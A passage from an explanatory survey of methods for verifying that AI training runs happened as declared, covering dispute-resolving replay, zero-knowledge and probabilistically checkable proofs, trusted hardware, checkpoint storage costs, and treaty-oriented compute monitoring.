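of the original training. For N = 20, this is about 5%, and a run of 78,000 steps takes four rounds. For N = 100, it is about 1% and takes three rounds, but the checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

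The second phase finds the disputed operation within that step. Each trainer lists all the operations, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer, in a fixed order with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs between the two lists.

- If the trainers list different operations or connect them differently, the referee checks which version matches the client's model.
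- If an input differs, the referee asks each trainer to show that the value came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. Only one of them can.
- If only the output differs, the referee recomputes the operation.

The last case takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split the largest matrix products into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

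Most of the computing time goes to running the training twice and making the results match exactly. Arun and colleagues use RepOps, their library that fixes the order of operations on every device. The table shows how much RepOps slowed training and how much computing time two such runs take compared with one ordinary run.

| Model and GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Two runs compared with one ordinary run |
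|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, A100 | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, T4 | 374% | 9.5 times |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, A100 | 312% | 8.2 times |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning, A100 | 126% | 4.5 times |

### One honest party instead of representative steps

These protocols don't need a representative sample, because someone repeats every step. They do need at least one honest party among those who ran the training. Verde guarantees that the referee will accept an honest trainer's result if there is one. If all the trainers are dishonest but submit different results, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts a false result. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for instance because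 they use the same data center.

The trainer also has to let someone else see the model and the data. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that two competing providers could audit each other, but a developer that keeps its model secret may not accept that.

Reproducibility becomes a stricter requirement because honest results must match exactly throughout the run. If two honest machines round one number differently at step 500, their later checkpoints will differ too, and the search will lead to step 500 even though nobody cheated. A tolerance on the final weights wouldn't help, because honest repetitions drift too far apart over a full run. For inference, Yao and colleagues solve this by applying a tolerance to each operation during the search, so that ordinary rounding differences don't count as disagreements. This is harder for training because honest runs drift apart.

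### Proving every step

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs neither a sample nor a second honest party. The trainer commits to its data and to the starting and final weights, then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that running the declared training algorithm on that data turns the starting weights into the final ones. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights and data secret, whereas replaying even a small share of a long run can expose most of the dataset.

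To build the proof, the trainer writes each step as a huge set of equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. The unknowns are all the step's intermediate values, including activations, gradients and new weights. The trainer commits to these values, and random challenges then test whether they satisfy the equations. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) how this works for a matrix product, where each entry is a long sum. The sumcheck method reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of checks, and a false claim almost certainly fails one of them.

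The proof for each step refers to hashes of the training state before and after that step. Two proofs fit together if the first ends with the hash that the second begins with. The trainer can fold the proofs into a single one by proving that it has checked the earlier ones, so the verifier doesn't have to check thousands. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop takes 7.6 milliseconds to check the proof for one step and 132 milliseconds to check a combined proof for 10,000 steps.

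A valid chain of proofs covers the whole run, with only a tiny probability that a false proof passes. Training also doesn't need to be reproducible across machines, because the verifier doesn't repeat any of it. But existing systems prove training in whole-number arithmetic, while GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers. Unless the trainer also uses whole-number arithmetic for the actual run, the proof describes a slightly different computation from the one that produced the model.

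The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proofs.

| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One step of the image classifier VGG-11 with 10 million weights, on 16 images | 22 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One LoRA step of a model with 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |

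Srivastava and colleagues put Kaizen at 22 minutes per step, while later papers cite 15. At 22 minutes, one pass through the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take 48 days. Srivastava and colleagues' own method took about six seconds per step on the same task. Liu and Sharma cite another proof system that takes under a second per update for 10 million weights, but still consider such methods usually too slow.

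The more recent systems handle far larger models, but LoRA trains only a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. VeriLoRA's developers estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues tested the system on a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, a proof took 253 seconds, which they report as 11,100 times as long as running the step. That would mean an ordinary step took 0.02 seconds, but an A100 at peak speed needs about 0.09 seconds for the forward pass alone, so the lower estimate is more believable. At 253 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days. Checking each proof took 40 seconds, far longer than repeating the step. Proofs of this kind are useful for keeping data private and removing the need for matching hardware, but they don't save the verifier any work.

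Proving a training step takes a lot of computing resources, largely because the step has so many intermediate values. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a result of the training instead of its steps. The trainer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, and this time does not depend on the length of the training. The proof confirms how well the model performs on the chosen texts, but not which data the trainer used or how it reached the weights.

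### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Random checks can give near certainty about a whole computation if it comes with a proof in the right form. This follows from the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, which Arora, Lund and colleagues published in full in 1998. If a claim has an ordinary proof that a computer can check in reasonable time, it also has an encoded proof, longer but still of manageable length, that a verifier can check by reading a small, fixed number of random places, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, while any attempt to prove a false claim fails at least half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 20 independent checks is therefore less than one in a million.

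The encoding spreads every error over many places. In the example with one weight, the replay errors of the four steps were 0, 5.5, 0 and 0, or 0, 11, 0 and 0 if we count in halves. A verifier who checks one step at random finds the error one time in four. Now use the four errors e₁ to e₄ as the coefficients of a polynomial modulo the prime 101:

E(x) = e₁ + e₂x + e₃x² + e₄x³ = 11x

If every step were valid, E(x) would be zero everywhere. Because of the one false step, it is zero only at x = 0, so a verifier who checks one of the 101 values at random finds the error 100 times out of 101.

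With 78,000 steps, the polynomial has degree at most 77,999, and unless all the errors are zero, it has at most 77,999 zeros. Modulo a prime near 2 billion, a single random check then misses an error at most 0.004% of the time, even if only one step is false. (A dishonest trainer could claim that E is zero everywhere, so a real proof needs further tests to confirm that the encoded values come from the actual steps.)

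An ordinary training log lacks this property, because one false step makes only one check fail. The root of a hash tree depends on every entry in the log, but the verifier can't tell from it whether the entries are correct. To get this property, the trainer has to encode the intermediate values of the whole training run, which is a large part of why cryptographic proofs take so much computation.

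The encoding also requires exact arithmetic. If every step had a small rounding error, E(x) would be nonzero almost everywhere even for an honest run. Researchers have begun to develop versions of sumcheck that tolerate small errors.

Liu and Sharma call their guarantee probabilistically checkable, but their system samples updates instead of encoding the run in this way. Their bound on the chance of missing k false updates is no better than 0.99ᵏ, so a run must contain about 300 false updates before the bound guarantees a 95% chance of detection.

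### The 2026 proposal for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a zero-knowledge proof system for the largest training runs. They cite an estimate that proving such a run with existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, but they believe their design would add only 2–10% to the trainer's costs.

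Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate values at every step, and devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines. Once the trainer can no longer change these records, the auditor reveals a random selection of steps. The trainer repeats those steps on its own hardware and proves that the results agree with the published hashes. The proof applies to the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs used, and it keeps the weights, data and model design secret.

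Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs and describe their design as an extension of that framework to AI training. However, the trainer doesn't encode the whole run. It produces cryptographic proofs only for the steps the auditor selects, and a false step elsewhere doesn't invalidate them. The chance of catching a false step therefore depends on how many steps are false and how many the auditor selects. The paper's security analysis gives a 0.004% chance of missing every false step if 1% of the steps are false and the auditor selects 1,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same audit has about a 1% chance of selecting it.

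Even within a selected step, the proof covers only a sample of the arithmetic. For most matrix products, the auditor checks 4,605 entries chosen at random, which almost certainly reveals an error that affects at least 1% of the product's entries. But one of these products in Llama 3.1 405B, the model used for the estimates, has about 34 million entries, so the sample has only about a 0.014% chance of including any particular entry.

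Proving every step would remove the first of these gaps. They estimate that one full step of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours to prove on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself.

The network recordings cover the whole run, although they don't include traffic between GPUs in the same machine. If the training needs communication between machines at every step, the auditor can count the exchanges and discover undeclared steps without sampling. The design therefore supports claims about the total amount of computation better than claims about exactly what happened in each step.

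The design still depends on unsolved problems. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even for a language model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a proof the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. They expect a working prototype to take about three years.

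### Hardware that certifies the program

Protected hardware is another way to cover every step. A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from its operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware also signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the protection extends to the GPU's memory and to the links between GPUs in the same system.

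If the certified program checks the data against the trainer's commitment, does all the training and signs a hash of the final weights, the signature covers the whole run. The verifier then doesn't have to assume that a sample of steps is representative or that the training is reproducible, but it does have to trust several other things.

A client that relies on attestation has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip securely and protect the signing keys. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the client loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. The software also needs a separate inspection, because attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it trains correctly.

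A measurement taken at launch may also miss programs that start later. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that measures AI programs while they run, but a central service sets the security rules and hands out the keys, so the verifier must also trust that service.

Governments may find it hard to agree on whom to trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a few companies make suitable chips, and estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

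Older GPUs have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) lets an unprotected GPU do the training while a protected processor checks some of its steps. The processor recomputes each selected step in FP32, and again in FP64 if its result differs unusually from the GPU's. It also adds up the smaller differences and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit, so a trainer can't exploit the tolerance at every checked step. A test of the gradient's size takes little compute and covers every step, but the processor recomputes only the selected ones, so the chance of finding one false step still depends on how many it selects.

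## Whether the two assumptions can hold for the largest training runs

The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights as Gensyn's OPEN-1B. Kimi K2 has about a trillion, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, but uses only about 32 billion for each token. At that size, checkpoints fill whole storage systems, machines fail during the run, and few outsiders own enough hardware to repeat even one segment.

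### A run with a trillion weights

A hypothetical training run uses 20,000 GPUs for 100 days to train a model with a trillion weights over 500,000 steps, so each step takes about 17 seconds. A checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes in total: four bytes for the weight itself, eight for Adam's two running averages, and two for the BF16 copy that the GPUs calculate with. A thousand checkpoints take 14 petabytes and divide the run into segments of 500 steps.

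A verifier who replays 30 random segments repeats 15,000 steps, or 3% of the run. If all 30 pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the segments would fail a replay. The table shows what happens if the trainer saves checkpoints more or less often.

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of the run in 30 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 30% |
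| 500 | 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 3% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 140 petabytes | 0.3% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 7,000 petabytes | 0.006% |

Shorter segments need more storage but reduce the replay error. If the rounding errors at each step were independent, a 50-step segment would have about a third of the error of a 500-step one. The real benefit is probably greater because training can amplify differences. A verifier would have to measure the benefit at the scale of the largest runs, since the existing measurements come from far smaller models.

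Saving a checkpoint every 500 steps means writing 1.6 gigabytes per second on average, which a large cluster can easily do, but saving one at every step would mean writing about 810 gigabytes per second.

### Regenerating checkpoints on request

A trainer that can repeat its own run exactly doesn't have to store every checkpoint. Suppose it keeps the 1,000 checkpoints but also publishes a hash of the complete state every 50 steps. The 10,000 hashes take up 320 kilobytes. The verifier can then choose segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the trainer loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to the start of the segment, and hands over the resulting state. The verifier confirms that this state matches the published hash and then replays the segment.

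A segment starts on average 225 steps after a stored checkpoint. To regenerate the starting states of 30 segments, the trainer repeats about 6,750 steps (1.4% of the run), plus up to 1,500 more if the verifier also needs the state at the end of each segment. The verifier repeats only 1,500 steps. Without regeneration, the same check would require 140 petabytes of storage.

The trainer can also use the method to reduce storage to 1.4 petabytes by keeping only 100 checkpoints, with segments of 500 steps. But each segment then starts 2,250 steps after a stored checkpoint on average, so preparing 30 segments separately requires repeating 67,500 steps, or 13.5% of the run.

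A trainer that regenerates old checkpoints instead of storing them must be able to repeat its computation exactly, but only on its own machines. The regenerated checkpoint has to match its hash to the last bit, though the verifier can still allow a tolerance in its own replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include this option in their proposal for cryptographic proofs. By default, their trainer stores the weights for only the latest 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B without the optimizer state. To answer questions about earlier steps, the trainer would have to regenerate those weights, which requires a record of the optimizer, the data loader, every source of randomness, the kernels and the order of additions.

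Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that exact repetition adds 1.6–8.2% to training time, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Exact repetition is much harder with tensor parallelism, because standard deterministic settings reduce the speed of the necessary communication by 64–89%. The researchers propose writing a special kernel to avoid this. DeepSeek's deterministic training of V4 suggests that a committed developer can solve such problems.

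### Failures and restarts

Replay may still be possible for a run on thousands of GPUs, but the log has to describe how they shared the work. Cankaya (2026) writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that exact replay requires the GPU type, the weights in the number format used, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions including any custom kernels, and the batch size. Cankaya argues that a verifier with this information can reproduce the arithmetic on different hardware, but has so far shown this only for inference.

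When a machine fails, the trainer may continue with fewer GPUs or rearrange the work. It can log the exact step of the change and the new layout. If the change comes 200 steps into a 500-step segment, the verifier replays 200 steps with the old layout and 300 with the new one. A verifier who doesn't know about the change will add some numbers in a different order than the trainer did. A comparison that tolerates small differences may still pass, but an exact comparison will fail.

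If a run crashes at step 120,300 and the trainer restarts it from the checkpoint at step 120,000, the log will contain two versions of those 300 steps, and only the second leads to the final model. The verifier can replay either version, provided the trainer restored the optimizer, the random-number generators and the position in the data, and logged any new settings. Trainers also restart runs deliberately, for example to skip a batch that destabilized the model. The trainer should log the abandoned steps too, because otherwise the verifier can't account for the computing they used. Gensyn's restarts of OPEN-1B show that this approach can work at a smaller scale.

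Silent hardware faults are more troublesome because the trainer may not know they occurred. At the rate Google estimated for Gemini, one every week or two, the 100-day run would have 7 to 14 faults. If each fault made one of the 1,000 segments fail, a check of 30 segments would include at least one failure 19% to 35% of the time, even if the trainer was honest. A fault also prevents the trainer from regenerating any state between the faulty step and the next stored checkpoint.

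A single failed replay therefore can't prove cheating. Cankaya points out that a mismatch alone isn't enough to identify its cause. Treating every technical error as a violation would soon destroy an agreement between states, while accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent. Cankaya recommends that the parties test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

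### Updates that arrive late

In most large runs, all GPUs compute their gradients from the same weights and wait for one another before the next step. Asynchronous training removes the wait. A group of GPUs may compute a gradient from weights that are already s updates old:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋ₛ, Bₜ)

The next weights now depend on an earlier state as well as the current one, so an ordinary checkpoint no longer contains everything the verifier needs to re-run a step. The order in which gradients arrive also depends on machine and network speed, which setting a random seed does not control.

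The trainer can still make such a run replayable, but must log the batch, the version of the weights used to compute the gradient, and the order of arrival for every update. The verifier then applies the updates one at a time in that order. Each checkpoint must also include the older weights still in use. In the trillion-weight example, a delay of up to four updates would add four BF16 copies, or 8 terabytes, to a 14-terabyte checkpoint. Replay becomes impractical if machines overwrite parts of the weights while others are reading them, because a gradient may then come from an unrecorded mixture of versions.

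Training across several data centers adds another difficulty for designs that monitor network traffic. The links between the centers carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure, according to the discussion in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online version of Cankaya's paper. It suggests treating each data center as a separate island and requiring an explanation for everything that enters or leaves it. The proof system of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover training at several sites.

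### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of frontier training, and its data include the model's own answers, which don't exist when the run begins. Shavit wanted trainers to commit to their data before training and noted in 2023 that there was no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning. A trainer can instead commit to each batch of answers and scores before the update that uses them. This fixes the data for that update but doesn't show where they came from.

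The verifier can replay the update with the logged answers. To check that the model produced those answers, it also needs the prompts, the random numbers used for sampling and the version of the weights that generated each answer.

This check can still work despite small numerical differences. Suppose the trainer's machine gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.600 and the verifier's gives it 0.601. The software chooses "yes" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability. With the same random number, both machines make the same choice unless the number lies between 0.600 and 0.601, which happens one time in a thousand. If they disagree, the verifier continues from the logged word, so one mismatch doesn't change the rest of the text. Because the verifier already has the whole text, it can check all the words in one pass, which is much faster than generating them. Cankaya lists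 recent methods that verify generated text in this way.

Scores are a separate problem because a verifier can rerun an automatic test of a computer program but can't repeat a human rating or a visit to a website that has since changed. The trainer can log the ratings and website responses, but the verifier then has to trust the log or find independent evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also checking that the trainer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it falsify the log, but leaves open how to do this reliably.

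### Who could replay a segment

The state of the trillion-weight model would fill the memory of 175 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results of training. A verifier could move part of the state to slower memory, but this would not reduce the amount of computation. The original run used 2 million GPU-days, so replaying 30 segments of 500 steps, or 3% of the run, would take 60,000 GPU-days. A facility with 1,000 GPUs of the same type and efficiency would need 60 days, or six days if each segment had 50 steps.

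Using the same hardware as the trainer gives the closest replay but can create a security problem, because a rival state may have designed or supplied the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests the verifier could compare results with those from its own hardware or emulate the trainer's chips. One expert interviewed for that report warned that emulation costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

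Keeping the training material secret may be harder than arranging the hardware for a replay. A replay needs the weights, data and code, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these could become some of a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see this material and will protect it. That assumption may be reasonable for a national regulator, but rival states are unlikely to accept it.

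Shavit proposed a trusted cluster, a group of chips that the trainer and the verifier both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The trainer first gives the verifier only hashes of the data. Later it brings the data into the cluster, and the verifier learns whether the replay matched and whether the run followed the rules. Shavit expected such clusters to be hard to maintain because they must stay compatible with each trainer's hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the verifier supplies and guards the equipment, while the trainer supervises its use and controls what leaves the room.

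Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same advanced chip. The 2026 design therefore places at least three small clusters inside the trainer's data center: one trusted by the trainer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each runs the same check on the same data, and the system releases a result only if all of them agree. Within each cluster, a simple device that its owner trusts can send the heavy calculations to fast, untrusted chips. The device gives these chips the inputs but not the trainer's claimed result, so they can't fake a match.

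Cankaya suggests that such a facility might fit in three server racks. That seems optimistic for replaying the trillion-weight run, because each of the three clusters would need room for the 14-terabyte state and enough GPUs to repeat the chosen steps in a reasonable time. Different kinds of chips would also have to produce exactly the same results, since ordinary rounding differences would otherwise look like a dispute.

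For commercial customers, protected hardware could replace a neutral facility. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which clients replay blocks of fine-tuning inside trusted execution environments and accept small rounding differences. Clients can divide the blocks among several environments to finish sooner.

### Proposals for AI rules and treaties

Shavit's 2023 paper started the policy discussion of sampled replay. Its scheme relies on a small tolerance for hardware noise and on two samples, one of chips to inspect and one of segments to replay. For a world with 10 million AI chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280. Shavit also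 proposed keeping some tests of the logs secret so a dishonest trainer couldn't prepare for all of them.

Later proposals use replay as one part of a larger system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, describes six layers of verification and combines replay with measurements of how much computing took place. The table compares four proposals.

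| Proposal | How it handles numerical variation | What the verifier samples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Accepts a small replay error | Chips, then training segments | Calculations only |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Removes the variation or models it statistically | Segments between neighbouring checkpoints | Small experiments by others |
| Cankaya | Requires exact replay from recorded details | Recorded network traffic | Exact emulation of inference, with 4 billion weights |
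| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Requires the trainer to repeat its steps exactly | Training steps, which the trainer then proves | Tests of components, no complete prototype |

None of these proposals has had a full trial on a frontier training run. The closest pilots test other parts of the problem. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code that would process their confidential information. The demonstration is relevant to a jointly controlled facility, but it didn't involve replaying training. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where participants were still planning small demonstrations that would connect network monitors to a secure verification cluster.

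Supporters think engineering and investment can close these gaps. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that workable approaches exist and that research now would lower the costs and security risks of later agreements. The 2025 report also expects serious political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible answer to every problem it identifies, but expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. It also says it is unclear which checks would be enough to rule out a false log.

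Su and colleagues consider exact replay difficult to deploy in optimized training and prefer to accept differences within a measured tolerance. The exact matches achieved so far across GPU types involve models far smaller than a trillion weights. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, warns that inspection rules would quickly become outdated. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons treaty still largely uses its 1997 protocols.

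Cost could also decide the matter. Shavit thought trainers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead, and Cankaya aims for monitoring equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Replaying 3% of a run fits within the 10% limit, but storage, deterministic training and a secure facility would add to the cost.

### Runs that have no log

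A replay can confirm that a logged run took place as described, but it can't reveal a run that the trainer never disclosed. To rule out undisclosed runs, a verifier has to account for the computing power in known data centers and look for chips elsewhere.

For known data centers, the verifier can compare the time the chips were active with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

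Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports values from below 1% to about 90%, so it is hard to guess. In the example, 20,000 GPUs work for 100 days, or 48 million GPU-hours. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, the declared run would account for all of those hours. But if the trainer achieved 50%, the run needed only 38.4 million, and the remaining 9.6 million would be enough for a hidden run with a quarter as much computing. Replay helps confirm the declared number of operations, but it doesn't show the utilization.

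Electrical measurements may show what the chips were doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a classifier distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy on model families it hadn't seen before. The researchers also recorded attempts at evasion, including training that used spare capacity while declared inference ran. They propose learning the electrical signature of the permitted work and flagging anything that differs from it. A 3% error rate would be a problem for routine monitoring, because 10,000 recordings of honestly declared work could produce 300 false alarms.

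Network monitoring is another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that hash and time-stamp all traffic entering or leaving a data center. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. Cankaya explains that training is harder to monitor this way than inference because most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. The devices must either surround the whole cluster or tap its very fast internal links. A simpler alternative is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that such limits affect training and inference differently, which could allow a data center to run models but not train large ones.

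These methods work only where the verifier can install equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the traffic proposal, does not cover hidden computing at other sites. Shavit proposes tracking every advanced chip from the factory to its owner and keeping a directory that inspectors could check. This is feasible partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that frontier training is detectable because it needs so much computing, and AMC Insights proposes using data on power grids and chip exports to detect it.

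Chips already sold are harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between two countries and reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If there were 10 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than seven times as many as the trillion-weight run used. Someone would still have to gather and power them without attracting attention. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about such secret projects and disagreement within the team.

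*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every public model to a verified training run. A model without a match would reveal an undeclared run, but a government could evade this check by keeping the model secret.

People who worked on a secret run could also report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 529 listed contributors to Llama 3, any of whom might have noticed a large violation. It recommends protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, but warns that this source of evidence will weaken as AI takes over more of the work and developers need fewer people.
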